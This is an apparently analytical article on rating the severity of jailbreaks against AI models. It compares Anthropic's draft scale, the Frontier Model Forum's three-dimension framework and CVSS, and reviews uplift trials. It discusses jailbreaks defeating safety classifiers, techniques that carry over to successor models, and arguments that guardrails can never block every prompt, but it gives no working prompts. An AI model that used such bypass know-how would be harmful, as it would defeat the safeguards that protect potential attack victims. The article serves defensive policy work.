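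There is still a good reason for the rule. The developer often grades a flaw in its own product, and Gleave and co-authors complained that developers already dispute the severity of what outsiders report. Resilient Cyber compares developers that maintain their own severity framework to software vendors that score their own vulnerabilities. If Anthropic could lower a level at its discretion, an outside researcher would have little reason to trust the result. Some upward bias seems acceptable to avoid that, at least while a high rating mainly takes up engineers' time. It would be much harder to accept if governments began to suspend models because of a CJS level.

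However, a developer that wants a low rating can still argue at the start that the capability gain is 0, so that it doesn't need to lower the level at the end. It only has to find another tool or model that produces the same result, which becomes easier the more it may include in the baseline. Anthropic itself argued this way when it defended Fable 5 in June, and it was probably right, but a developer with a weaker case could make the same argument.

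It is also unclear whether a rater can raise the level of a jailbreak that scores 0 for capability gain. Anthropic describes the override as an adjustment to the level that comes from the sum, and a jailbreak with no capability gain never gets a sum. Such a jailbreak could still be part of a dangerous combination, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for raising a level. If the stopping rule takes priority, the rater would have to record it as informational.

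## How does the Frontier Model Forum's framework rate a jailbreak?

The Frontier Model Forum's framework rates a jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how wide its scope is and how easy it is to deploy. Ferreira reported these three dimensions in Tom's Hardware on 10 November 2026. Several details remain unconfirmed: the framework's exact title, its definitions and levels, the range of harms it covers, how it combines the three grades and whether anyone can override the result.

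Anthropic's July draft can't fill these gaps, because the Forum may have changed any of the draft's rules or started over. The Forum's earlier reports are more useful, because its members had already spent more than a year working out how to tell when a whole model is dangerous, and they had left open several questions that also come up in rating a jailbreak.

### Capability gain

A rater who grades capability gain has to know what attackers could do before the jailbreak, which attackers to consider and how much improvement counts. The Forum's members had not agreed on any of these by February 2026.

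The baseline is what attackers could already do. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) treats the choice of baseline as an open question that common industry practice might help resolve. A shared severity framework is an obvious place to agree on one. When Anthropic defended Fable 5 in June, it chose the comparison models itself, and a rival or a government could have chosen others.

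In its February 2026 report on cyber risk, the Frontier Model Forum suggested comparing a new model with a reference model to see whether its abilities are materially different. The same method would suit jailbreaks. A rater could give the same tasks to the jailbroken model and to the tools and models on a dated list that all six companies accept, then look at the tasks that only the jailbroken model completes. If the jailbroken model found 19 flaws in a test program and the tools on the list found 18 of them, the rating would depend on how dangerous the remaining flaw was.

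Someone would have to keep that list up to date, and the Forum has little record of revising its documents. Its publications page lists four issue briefs from 2024 and 2025 whose titles begin with "Preliminary", but no revised edition of any of them. A cyber baseline would probably be out of date within a year or two because open-weight models have been catching up so quickly, whereas a classification of safety tests can stay useful for that long without revision.

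Choosing the attacker is harder because the members' own safety frameworks differ on it. Each framework sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company must assess the model further or add safeguards. The February report collects the thresholds for cyberattacks, which are summarised here. For Microsoft and OpenAI, the summary gives only the "high" level.

| Company | Attacker | What the model must make possible |
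|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Moderately skilled, at about undergraduate level | Finding new, high-value vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Not specified | Greatly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google | Not specified | High-impact attacks that add to expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Not specified | Automated break-ins to well-protected company networks, exploitation of critical unknown flaws before defenders can patch them, or widespread economic damage from scams |
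| Microsoft | Low to medium skill | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| OpenAI | Not specified | Automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automated discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities |

Only Amazon's threshold names a baseline, which is other publicly available research or tools. According to the Frontier Model Forum, its members' frameworks mostly concern attackers with little skill and generally set no threshold for expert, well-resourced groups, although those groups may be able to do the most harm. Anthropic's July draft, by contrast, reserves its top score for expert-level output or a large benefit to experts. A jailbreak that made many novices moderately competent would worry most of the Forum's members but fall short of that score. If the Forum's framework follows its members' thresholds, it should rate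 such a jailbreak higher than the July draft does, though this is an inference.

The members also describe the size of a dangerous gain with words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material". The Forum acknowledged in February that each developer has to use its own judgement in applying these words, which makes it difficult to compare companies. The problem is worse for a severity scale, because five levels need four boundaries instead of the single threshold between acceptable and unacceptable.

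Some jailbreaks are easy to rate. If free tools produce everything the jailbroken model does, the attacker gains nothing. Help with a step that attackers already find easy is a small gain, even if the model's answer looks impressive. The gain is large if the model completes a step that has been stopping attackers. The Forum advises developers to look for these bottlenecks when they plan their safeguards, and looking for them would also help raters.

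### Scope

"Scope" most naturally means what Anthropic calls breadth, the number of different harmful tasks on which the same jailbreak works. But a simple count can mislead. Suppose a jailbreak works on 12 of the 40 tasks a rater tries. If all 12 involve scouting a target, the attacker still has to get in, take control and do the damage without help. If the 12 are spread over every stage of an attack, the jailbreak may get the attacker through the whole attack.

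The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers use established lists of attack stages and techniques to plan for cyberattacks. One example is the Cyber Kill Chain, which follows an attack from preparation to its final objective. A rater could choose test tasks from every stage and report which stages the jailbreak helps with. A jailbreak with narrow scope would help with a single type of flaw at a single stage, while one with wide scope would work at nearly every stage against many kinds of target.

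"Scope" could also mean the number of models on which a jailbreak works. The July draft doesn't count this, but the Forum has more reason to count it than any single developer does. Its members share information about flaws in their models, and the Forum gives jailbreaks as its first example of such a flaw. A company that receives a report of a jailbreak will want to know whether its own model is vulnerable.

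The number of models a jailbreak works on is a poor measure of harm, because an attacker who has one model that writes working exploits gains little from a second. The number matters more for fixing the jailbreak. If a technique works on four companies' models and only one company blocks it, the attacker can switch to another company's model.

When a jailbreak technique works on several developers' models, the developers may again cite each other's models as the baseline. The Forum could prevent this by rating the technique once for all affected models, against the capabilities attackers had before anyone discovered it. A developer acting alone can't easily do this because it may not know that the technique works on other developers' models. It is unclear whether the Forum's framework includes such a rule.

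### Ease of deployment and discoverability

Anthropic's July draft scores the effort of using a known technique (ease of weaponization) separately from how easily an attacker can learn it (discoverability). In place of these two scores, the Forum's framework has only ease of deployment. That name suggests something close to ease of weaponization, so the Forum probably either dropped discoverability or merged it into ease of deployment. It may instead have kept discoverability outside the three main grades, for example as a reason to adjust the result.

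Leaving out discoverability would change some ratings substantially. In the earlier example, jailbreak A was a public prompt that worked on many tasks but gave little help, and jailbreak B was a confidential technique that produced expert-level attacks. Under the July draft's four axes, A scored 12 out of 16 and B scored 6. Without discoverability, A scores 8 out of 12 and B still scores 6, which cuts A's lead from six points to two. Publishing B would raise its score by four points under the July draft, but would not change its score if discoverability were left out.

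A good argument for dropping discoverability is that a rater can't observe it directly. A rater can measure ease of deployment by giving the technique to several people with different levels of skill and recording how many succeed, how long they take and how many attempts they need. But no comparable test shows whether a criminal group has already found the technique and kept it secret.

The Forum's members had faced a similar choice with their thresholds. The Forum wrote in February that thresholds based on risk most directly measure what matters, but are difficult to apply reliably because future risks are uncertain. Thresholds based on the computing power used in training are the easiest to measure, but more computing power doesn't always mean more danger. Most members chose capability thresholds, which fall between the two. If they reasoned the same way about jailbreaks, they would have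 preferred dimensions that a rater can test, but no stated reason for the change has been confirmed.

Merging the two axes would be harder to defend. Suppose a single sentence defeats a model's safeguards and only one researcher knows it. The jailbreak is very hard to obtain but trivial to use, so a merged grade would put it somewhere in the middle and hide the most useful fact about it, that it becomes an emergency as soon as the sentence leaks. Discoverability still matters for deciding what to fix first, since an engineer choosing between two otherwise equal jailbreaks should start with the public one. The best solution may be to record it separately from the grade.

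Ease of deployment could also overlap with capability gain. The Forum's members broadly agree that a model crosses a critical line if it can carry out a whole cyberattack without human help. Unlocking that ability is a large gain in capability, and it also makes the jailbreak very easy to deploy, because the attacker has almost nothing left to do. If both grades rise for the same reason, the framework counts one fact twice. The July draft has a similar but milder overlap between capability gain and ease of weaponization.

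### Three grades and one rating

The comparison with CVSS suggests that the three grades are combined into one overall rating, but the rule for doing so is unconfirmed. That rule matters at least as much as the dimensions. The technique that Amazon's researchers reported in June is a good test of any such rule because, by Anthropic's account, it gave attackers nothing new, reached only one borderline behaviour and was very easy to use. On an illustrative scale from 0 to 4, it might score 0 for capability gain, 1 for scope and 4 for ease of deployment.

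| Way of combining the grades | Amazon's technique (0, 1, 4) | Jailbreak A (1, 3, 4) | Jailbreak B (4, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add them, out of 12 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Multiply them, out of 64 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| Rank by capability gain, then use the others to break ties | Third | Second | First |

When the grades are added together, a technique that gives attackers nothing scores only one point lower than one that produces expert-level attacks. A framework that adds its grades therefore needs something like the July draft's stopping rule.

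Multiplication gives Amazon's technique a 0 without a special rule, but it still ranks jailbreak A, which is widely known but not very useful, well ahead of B. Only the third method puts B first. Its weakness is that scope and ease of deployment only break ties between jailbreaks with the same capability gain. A prompt that gives millions of people modest help could therefore never outrank one that gives a single specialist a lot.

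The Forum could publish a table, rather than a formula, that assigns a level to each combination of grades. Five grades on each dimension would give 125 combinations, a manageable number, and experts could judge the difficult ones directly. The table could treat a capability gain of 0 as harmless and give wide scope more weight when the gain is large. It would take longer to agree on, since six companies could argue about each entry, but they would at least be arguing about recognisable cases.

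### Which harms does it cover?

Anthropic's draft covers only cyberattacks, but the Forum says its members' information-sharing agreement also has them exchange reports on AI abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and on models acting autonomously. A framework for all jailbreaks would fit that work, but so would one that began with cyberattacks, where the dispute over Fable 5 had made the need for one most obvious.

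Even a framework limited to cyberattacks would have to define what counts as one, and the Forum's members differ on fraud and scams. One of Meta's cyber thresholds is widespread economic damage through fraud and scams. Anthropic places them outside the scope of Fable 5's cyber classifiers unless they involve malware or something similar. A jailbreak that got a model to run convincing scams on thousands of people would be a cyber problem for Meta but a different kind of problem for Anthropic.

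The three dimensions would be harder to apply to biological weapons. In computer security, wide scope is dangerous partly because an attacker can repeat the attack on many targets. A biological attack might need to succeed only once, so a jailbreak that helped with a single pathogen could be catastrophic despite its narrow scope. Capability gain would also be harder to establish. A rater can test an exploit on an isolated computer, but nobody can safely test a biological weapon, so the grade would depend much more on expert opinion.

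The Forum has handled biological and cyber risk both separately and together. Its publications page lists a May 2025 brief on biosafety thresholds and the February 2026 report on cyber risk, but also a July 2026 brief on multilingual testing for both kinds of risk. If the severity framework covers both, it would make sense to keep the three dimensions and write separate grading criteria for each field. It would then take further work to show that a "high" cyber jailbreak was as serious as a "high" biological one.

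### Severity ratings and capability thresholds

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, while a severity rating concerns how much of that ability one jailbreak releases. A jailbreak that removes every safeguard still gives an attacker little of value if the model is too weak to help with a serious attack. Even when a model is well above the threshold, a jailbreak may release only a harmless part of what it can do. The same prompt can therefore deserve different ratings on two models from the same company.

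People could easily confuse jailbreak ratings with model ratings, because the two can use the same words. Microsoft rates models' cyber risk as low, medium, high or critical, and OpenAI also uses "high" and "critical". Anthropic's July draft uses Microsoft's four words to rate jailbreaks. An official who hears about a "low" jailbreak in a "high" model needs to know that these are separate scales. The names of the Forum's levels are unconfirmed, but numbers or different words would be less confusing.

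The members' thresholds could still help define the top of a severity scale. Developers add safeguards because a model has crossed a threshold, so a jailbreak that unlocks the ability described in that threshold defeats the safeguards' purpose. It would be reasonable to give every such jailbreak the highest rating.

The companies' thresholds differ. Suppose a jailbreak lets a moderately skilled person find new, valuable flaws in old industrial software and automate attacks on them. This closely matches Amazon's threshold, but not Meta's threshold for unknown flaws, which covers critical flaws in current, popular software that follows good security practice. If each company used its own threshold to define the top level, the same jailbreak could get the highest rating at Amazon and a lower one at Meta. A common scale needs a shared definition, and in February the Frontier Model Forum still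 listed the meaning of "significantly enable" among its open questions.

A jailbreak can also show that a developer underestimated its model. Suppose a developer releases a model with light safeguards because its tests placed the model below the threshold. If someone then uses a jailbreak to produce an attack that the tests suggested was beyond the model, the developer has to repeat its assessment as well as fix the jailbreak, because the model may need stronger safeguards against every technique, including ones nobody has reported yet.

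As of the February report, the Forum's members had also not decided how to treat help that is small for each attacker but reaches enough novices to shift the balance between attackers and defenders, compared with help that lets one attacker do enormous damage. Any rule for combining the severity framework's three grades involves this choice. The rule could let wide scope and easy deployment raise a jailbreak with a small capability gain to a high level, which would give weight to the threat from many novices. Limiting the level by the capability gain would instead give priority to the single dangerous attacker.

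## What does the framework borrow from CVSS, and where does the comparison fail?

CVSS gives vendors, customers and governments a common number for the severity of a software flaw. The first version came out in February 2005, and nearly all security teams now use the scores, according to SC Media. FIRST, a US non-profit for teams that respond to computer security incidents, owns and maintains the system.

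Ferreira described the Forum's framework as CVSS-style, but which CVSS features the Forum copied is unconfirmed. The comparison is still useful, because two decades of CVSS have shown what such scores do well and how people misuse them.

### How CVSS works

CVSS 3.1, from 2019, is the version that vulnerability databases have published most widely. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* divides the scoring into a base score and two optional adjustments. Vendors usually publish only the base score, which covers the features of a flaw that don't change over time or depend on where the software runs.

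Half of the base questions concern exploitability, or how easy the flaw is to use. The analyst asks whether an attacker can reach the flaw over the internet, whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, whether the attacker already needs an account on the system, and whether someone else has to act, such as by opening a file. Three more concern impact, which is the loss of confidentiality, integrity (whether the data can still be trusted) and availability. The last question is whether the damage crosses a security boundary into other systems.

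In CVSS 3.1, "scope" refers to whether a flaw lets an attacker out of the vulnerable program, so a flaw that works on a single program can still have a changed scope. In Ferreira's description of the Forum's framework, scope means how broad a jailbreak is. This difference could confuse security teams who read the Forum's ratings.

CVSS's optional adjustments cover factors that change over time, such as whether working attack code or a patch exists, and factors that differ between organisations, such as how much a company depends on the affected system. FIRST also names ranges of scores: none (0), low (0.1 to 3.9), medium (4.0 to 6.9), high (7.0 to 8.9) and critical (9.0 and above). Anthropic's July draft uses the same five names, but its levels are meant to be exponential, whereas a CVSS score of 10 isn't any particular number of times worse than a 5.

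### Scoring Log4Shell

An attacker can exploit Log4Shell over the internet, reliably, without an account and without a victim's help. CVSS 3.1 turns those four answers into the weights 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, and the formula in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, multiplies them:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

The attacker can read everything, change everything and shut everything down, so each of the three impact answers is "high", with a weight of 0.56. The formula combines them as 1 − (1 − 0.56)³, or about 0.915. Log4Shell also lets the attacker go beyond Log4j itself, so the scope changes and the impact is:

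Impact = 7.52 × (0.915 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.915 − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 6.05

The formula multiplies the sum of the two results by 1.08, which gives 10.73, and caps the base score at 10.0. If the damage had stayed within one security boundary, the score would have been 9.8.

Because the CVSS formula adds ease to harm, it can give very different flaws the same rating, a problem it partly shares with the July draft. A flaw that anybody on the internet can easily exploit, but that leaks only a little information, scores 5.3, which is "medium". A flaw that gives complete control of a machine, but only to someone with physical access, administrator privileges, favourable conditions and a cooperative victim, scores 6.0, which is also "medium".

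CVSS also has a stopping rule, which gives a flaw with no impact a score of 0 however easy it is to exploit. The rule produces the same kind of jump in scores as in Anthropic's draft. If an analyst changes one impact answer from "none" to "low", the score for an easily exploited flaw rises from 0 to 5.3.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) describes version 4.0, released that November. Analysts now score the impact on the vulnerable system separately from the impact on other systems, which can include human safety, and no longer use the term "scope". They also assess whether an attack depends on particular conditions in the target, such as winning a race between two processes. Labels distinguish a base score (CVSS-B) from one that also accounts for current threats and the user's own systems (CVSS-BTE). Version 4.0 also added supplemental questions, such as whether attackers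 can automate an attack, which give context but don't change the score.

CVSS 4.0 also dropped the formula. It sorts the possible combinations of answers into 270 groups and looks up a score for each, an approach that Radical Notion's *CVSS 4.0 vs 3.1* calls a MacroVector model. Experts ranked the groups by comparing examples. A similar table of 125 combinations would suit the Forum's three grades, and the CVSS ranking is some evidence that experts can agree on a table of that size.

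### What carries over to jailbreaks

The vector string, a short record that accompanies each CVSS score, is probably the most useful thing to borrow. For Log4Shell, it is CVSS:3.1/AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:C/C:H/I:H/A:H. Each part after the version number records one rating, so AC:L means attack complexity is low. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the string as well, so a reader who disagrees with the score can point to the rating that seems wrong.

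A similar record would suit jailbreaks especially well, because a developer could publish the grades for capability gain, scope and ease of deployment without revealing the prompt. The record would need a date and the model version. It is unclear whether the Forum asks its members to publish such a record.

The framework also borrows CVSS's separate scores for ease and harm, and its rule that only what the attacker gains counts. If an attacker could already read a file, and the flaw lets them change it, FIRST tells analysts to score the loss of integrity but not the loss of confidentiality. Jailbreak raters apply the same idea when they score capability gain, but they compare against everything that attackers can get elsewhere, whereas CVSS analysts compare against the access this attacker already had to the system.

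The Forum's three dimensions don't include discoverability, which may be because the Forum modeled them on CVSS, though this is a guess. FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker has already found the flaw, so CVSS has no score for discoverability. CVSS accounts for public attack code, but only as an adjustment to the base score.

### Code and learned behaviour

Log4Shell is a flaw in one feature of one library, so engineers can identify the code responsible, list the affected versions and check whether a machine runs one of them. A jailbreak, by contrast, works because of how a model's many parameters together respond to a prompt, so engineers can't find the part that gave the answer and delete it.

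This makes it hard to say where one jailbreak ends and another begins. Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that unlocks one harmful task, and 20 small changes of wording unlock 20 more. A rater could count these as 21 narrow jailbreaks, or as one technique with much wider scope and so a higher rating. With software, the repair usually shows what to count as one flaw, because flaws that share a cause disappear together. Raters could similarly count all the prompts stopped by the same change to the safeguards as one jailbreak, but they would often need to rate it before anyone had made the change.

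Chance also plays a larger part in jailbreaks than in software attacks. In CVSS 3.1, low attack complexity means that the attacker can expect the attack to work repeatedly. Version 4.0 partly allows for attacks that need several launches, but its metric for attack conditions has only two values, so an attack that works half the time is rated the same on it as one that works once in a thousand tries. This may be good enough for software, where such attacks are a special case, but jailbreaks often work only some of the time, so a scale for them needs finer steps.

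The contrast is weaker when the failure is in a safety classifier, which a developer can retrain without changing the main model, as Anthropic did in June. But the classifier still learned its behaviour from examples, so its developer can't tell from inspecting it which prompts it will miss.

### Patches and retrained safeguards

Once a company installs a correct software patch, the old attack fails every time. Anthropic's new classifier blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, a figure that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation checked independently, according to Resilient Cyber. That is a good result, but unlike a correct patch, the classifier may still let some attempts through. If it missed one attempt in 100 and attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 tries. The figure also covers only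 the reported technique, which an attacker can reword.

There are theoretical reasons to expect that some rewording of a prompt will always get past a model's guardrails. The newsletter Resilient Cyber describes a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof extends Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The newsletter concludes that jailbreaks are permanent, which seems right. But the proof doesn't show that the remaining jailbreaks will be easy to find or will unlock anything important. Developers could still make jailbreaks less severe even if they can't eliminate them.

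Developers sometimes don't block even known techniques. In May 2026, *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Software patching is also less straightforward than the comparison suggests. The first patch for Log4Shell left some configurations vulnerable, so the maintainers released another, and each affected organisation had to find and update its copies of Log4j. By contrast, a company that runs its model on its own servers can give every user a new classifier at once. The developer of an open-weight model is worse off than either, since it can't recall the copies that people have downloaded.

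CVSS 3.1 lets analysts record whether a flaw has an official fix, a temporary fix, an unofficial workaround or no fix. None of these describes a safeguard that stops most attempts. A more useful report on a jailbreak would give the share of attempts that still succeed after the fix, both with the original wording and with new variants, and how many more harmless requests the fix blocks. A developer that reported only the original prompt's success rate could make a weak fix look complete.

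### A constant score and a falling one

Cisco's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Q & A* says that a CVSS base score, "once set, is not expected to change". Log4Shell's base score is still 10.0, years after the patch. The optional adjustment for changes over time makes little difference. An official fix multiplies the score by 0.95, which would lower Log4Shell's to 9.5. Even if an analyst chose the lowest-scoring answer to every question in the adjustment, the score would be 8.0, which is still "high".

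In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell today is rated CJS-0, because attackers no longer need an AI model to find the flaw. This doesn't conflict with the CVSS rating, because the draft rates how much the jailbreak helps an attacker, while CVSS rates the flaw itself. An attacker who finds an unpatched server can still take it over completely.

The framework's design conflicts with that of CVSS, which puts the constant features of a vulnerability in the base score and everything else in the adjustments. A jailbreak scale built the same way would have almost nothing in its base score, because capability gain depends on what other tools can do, and scope and ease of deployment can change whenever the developer updates the safeguards.

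The record of the test, which includes the model version, the date, the tasks, the number of attempts and the model's output, stays constant. If the Forum's members kept those details from a 2026 test, rather than only its "high" grade, a rater could recalculate the grade a year later without repeating the jailbreak, by checking whether newer tools could produce the same output.

### Who suffers the harm

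CVSS measures impact on systems. When someone jailbreaks a model to write malware, the harm falls on the malware's victims. The model itself loses no customer data, its files stay intact, and it keeps answering other users. An analyst who looked only at the model could reasonably score the impact as zero, which would make the whole score zero under the stopping rule.

CVSS version 3.1 allows for damage to other systems, and version 4.0 scores it separately. But FIRST tells analysts to limit the impact to a reasonable final outcome that they are confident the attacker can achieve. That is fairly easy when a flaw in one program exposes the machine it runs on. A jailbreak rater doesn't know who the victim will be, and the attacker still has to carry out the attack, usually by exploiting a different flaw in the victim's software. So the rater has to estimate the harm from a range of possible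 crimes, which takes much more judgement than tracing the effects of a bug.

A jailbreak can harm people outside the system that contains the flaw, which also changes who can respond. Software vendors issue a base score for a reasonable worst case, and customers refine it for their own systems, as FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* explains. A hospital can learn that a flaw affects its patient records and patch those machines first. If it learns that a jailbreak of someone else's model is "critical", it can't repair the model, and it may not know which of its own systems are at greater risk. The developer can act, but it suffers only part of the harm if it doesn't. Software vendors already have a conflict of interest when they rate their own flaws, and the developer's rating is harder to trust than theirs for this reason.

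The CVSS approach fits better when a company connects a model to its own systems and an attacker uses the model against it. The company running the model is then the one harmed, and it can limit what the model can access. It would make sense for customers to adjust the severity rating in these cases, but Resilient Cyber expects most organisations won't bother, because most didn't with CVSS.

### Severity is not the likelihood of attack

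The main lesson from CVSS in practice is that people treat a severity score as a measure of risk, even though it leaves out how likely an attack is. A flaw can score 9.8 because an attacker could easily take over a machine, even if no one ever tries.

Suppose, as an invented example, that attackers exploit 1,000 of the 100,000 software flaws found in a year, and that a company decides to fix the 40,000 that score 7.0 or more on CVSS. Even if those included every exploited flaw, the company would fix 39 unexploited flaws for every exploited one.

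Resilient Cyber cites research that found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone is no better than picking them at random. FIRST itself recommends adding information about threats and the user's own systems to the base score. Even so, US federal agencies for years set their repair deadlines mainly by base score. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced those rules with directive BOD 26-04.

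Security teams now have other tools to use alongside CVSS:

- The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, it uses more than 1,400 features of each flaw and its surroundings, and can give the same protection as a CVSS-based policy for an eighth of the work. In the example above, the company would fix 5,000 flaws instead of 40,000. EPSS doesn't take account of how much a particular company depends on the affected system.
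- Lists of known exploited flaws, such as CISA's, record confirmed attacks. They are the strongest evidence that a flaw matters, but a flaw gets onto the list only after someone has attacked with it, and the lists miss some attacks.
- Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which CISA's directive adopts, is a decision tree. A team answers a few questions, such as whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, and the answers lead to an action instead of a number. It can use parts of CVSS as inputs, and CERT/CC's *Attack Vector* sets out the CVSS question about remote access in a form that SSVC can use.

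The July draft only partly separates severity from likelihood. Discoverability gives some indication of how likely an attack is, and Anthropic adds it to the same total as capability gain. The Forum's three reported dimensions are closer to pure severity, which is a cleaner design but makes a way to assess likelihood more important.

### What would the equivalents be for jailbreaks?

A list of exploited jailbreaks looks like the easiest to start, because a developer that hosts its own model can see the prompts, while a software vendor usually can't see attacks on its customers' machines. But the developer would have to decide what counts as exploitation. Attempts to exploit Log4Shell on a stranger's server are nearly always hostile, while many people who try a jailbreak are researchers or are just curious. A useful entry would need evidence that someone obtained harmful help and intended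 to use it, which prompt logs may not provide. The list would also miss most attacks with open-weight models.

The list would probably have to be private. CISA publishes its list because thousands of organisations need to know what to patch. Only a developer can fix a jailbreak, so a public list with enough detail to identify each technique would help attackers more than anyone else. The Forum's members already share jailbreaks with each other and could note whether they had seen real misuse. Outside researchers could contribute less because, according to Gleave and co-authors, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks.

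An equivalent of EPSS is much further off. EPSS is trained on a very large number of past flaws, each with its own identifier, and on data from companies that detect attacks around the world. Jailbreaks have no common identifiers, and developers keep most of their records private. Models also change so quickly that last year's misuse may not predict this year's well. As a rough substitute, a developer could count how often a technique appears in its traffic and check whether that number is rising. This would at least distinguish a technique that is spreading from one that only its discoverer has used.

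A decision tree needs far less data, so developers could borrow that part of the software world's experience now. The developer might first ask whether the jailbreak gives attackers anything they can't get elsewhere. If it doesn't, the developer records it and moves on. If it does, the developer asks whether anybody outside the reporting team is using it, and then whether a fix would block many honest users. The Amazon technique would stop at the first question, if Anthropic's account of it is right. If a technique produced expert-level attacks but was still secret, the developer might fix it within days and keep the model online. If criminals were already using the same technique and no fix was ready, the developer might restrict access to the model. The capability gain would be the same in the last two cases, so the developer couldn't distinguish them by a severity rating alone.

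## Would two raters give the same jailbreak the same rating?

The closest direct evidence comes from software security, where researchers have asked CVSS users to score the same flaws independently. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who used CVSS at work and had an average of 6.5 years' experience with it. Each person scored four of eight real flaws from short written descriptions.

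The study focused on three CVSS questions that experienced users said caused arguments: where an attack can come from (attack vector), whether a victim has to do something (user interaction), and whether the damage crosses a security boundary (scope). Raters disagreed on all three. If a share *p* of raters gives one answer and the rest give another, two raters picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Two raters who answered by tossing coins would agree 50% of the time.

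| Question | Flaw | Approximate split | Chance that two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Malicious PDF opened in Chrome | 70/30 | 58% |
| Attack vector | Malicious PDF opened in Acrobat | 60/40 | 52% |
| User interaction | Harmful code that runs when the victim clicks a link | 76/24 | 64% |
| User interaction | Harmful code stored on a page the victim visits | 58/42 | 51% |
| Scope | Each of five flaws | 60/40 | 52% |

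One participant wrote that asking ten people about scope gets you "10 coin tosses". Such disagreement can change a flaw's severity level. The Chrome flaw's official score is 8.8 ("high"), but a rater who changes only the scope answer gets 9.6 ("critical").

Participants also disagreed with their own earlier ratings. Nine months later, 59 of them rescored two of their original flaws, mixed in with two new ones, and 68% gave at least one of the original two a different severity. For individual flaws, the share who changed the severity ranged from 34% to 56%.

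Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. Raters who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of all raters had never read them. When the researchers asked what the availability question measures, 57% chose the same wrong answer and 38% chose the right one. Even with more raters, a majority vote would still have produced the wrong answer.

Raters were also reluctant to give a zero. Two of the eight flaws were weaknesses that can help an attacker but do no damage by themselves, such as a server that reveals which version of its software it runs. The CVSS stopping rule would arguably give both a 0, but only 9% and 7% of raters did so. One participant wanted a "low" result and picked answers until the calculator produced it. The similar rule in Anthropic's July draft may have the same problem, because a rater who feels that any successful bypass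 deserves some points can avoid the rule by scoring the capability gain as 1.

The study probably overstates everyday disagreement in some ways. The researchers chose questions they expected to cause trouble, and participants worked alone, although more than half said colleagues always or often review their scores. But the researchers also avoided the questions that depend most on context, including those about impact. Capability gain depends on context at least as much as impact does, so raters may find it harder to rate than anything in the table.

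### Measuring capability gain

Raters might agree more if they could measure capability gain instead of judging it. The most direct way to measure it is an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with an AI model and others without one.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a large trial of this kind in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet. The others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The trial therefore measured roughly what a novice would gain from a jailbreak that completely defeated the classifiers.

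Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models did somewhat better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it, and even this trial couldn't establish whether the capability gain was zero.

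The researchers also compared the results with predictions from subject experts and skilled forecasters, who had expected 12% of people to complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Both figures were too high, and the large benefit they expected did not appear. A rater who grades capability gain by judgement makes the same kind of forecast, usually with less time to think.

Results can be very different on other tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices hard biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The two studies used many of the same models, so much of the difference probably comes from the tasks. Describing a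 laboratory procedure correctly is easier than carrying it out by hand. A rater relying on the computer study could reasonably grade the models high for capability gain, while one relying on the laboratory trial could grade them near zero.

Cyberattacks happen on computers, so they may be more like Zhang's tasks than like laboratory work. But Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than novices who used them. A test of the model alone can therefore overstate what a novice could do with it.

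No developer could run an uplift trial for every jailbreak report. The 153 participants in the laboratory trial, which the Frontier Model Forum helped fund, attended about 37 four-hour sessions each, or some 22,600 hours in total. At an assumed $20 an hour, their time would cost about $450,000, not counting staff, equipment and materials. Hong and colleagues later calculated that even with that many participants, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

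A trial would also require the developer to give dozens of people a working jailbreak and leave it unfixed for weeks. The baseline might change in the meantime. Two new models came out during the laboratory trial, and the researchers gave participants access to both.

### The jailbreak tax

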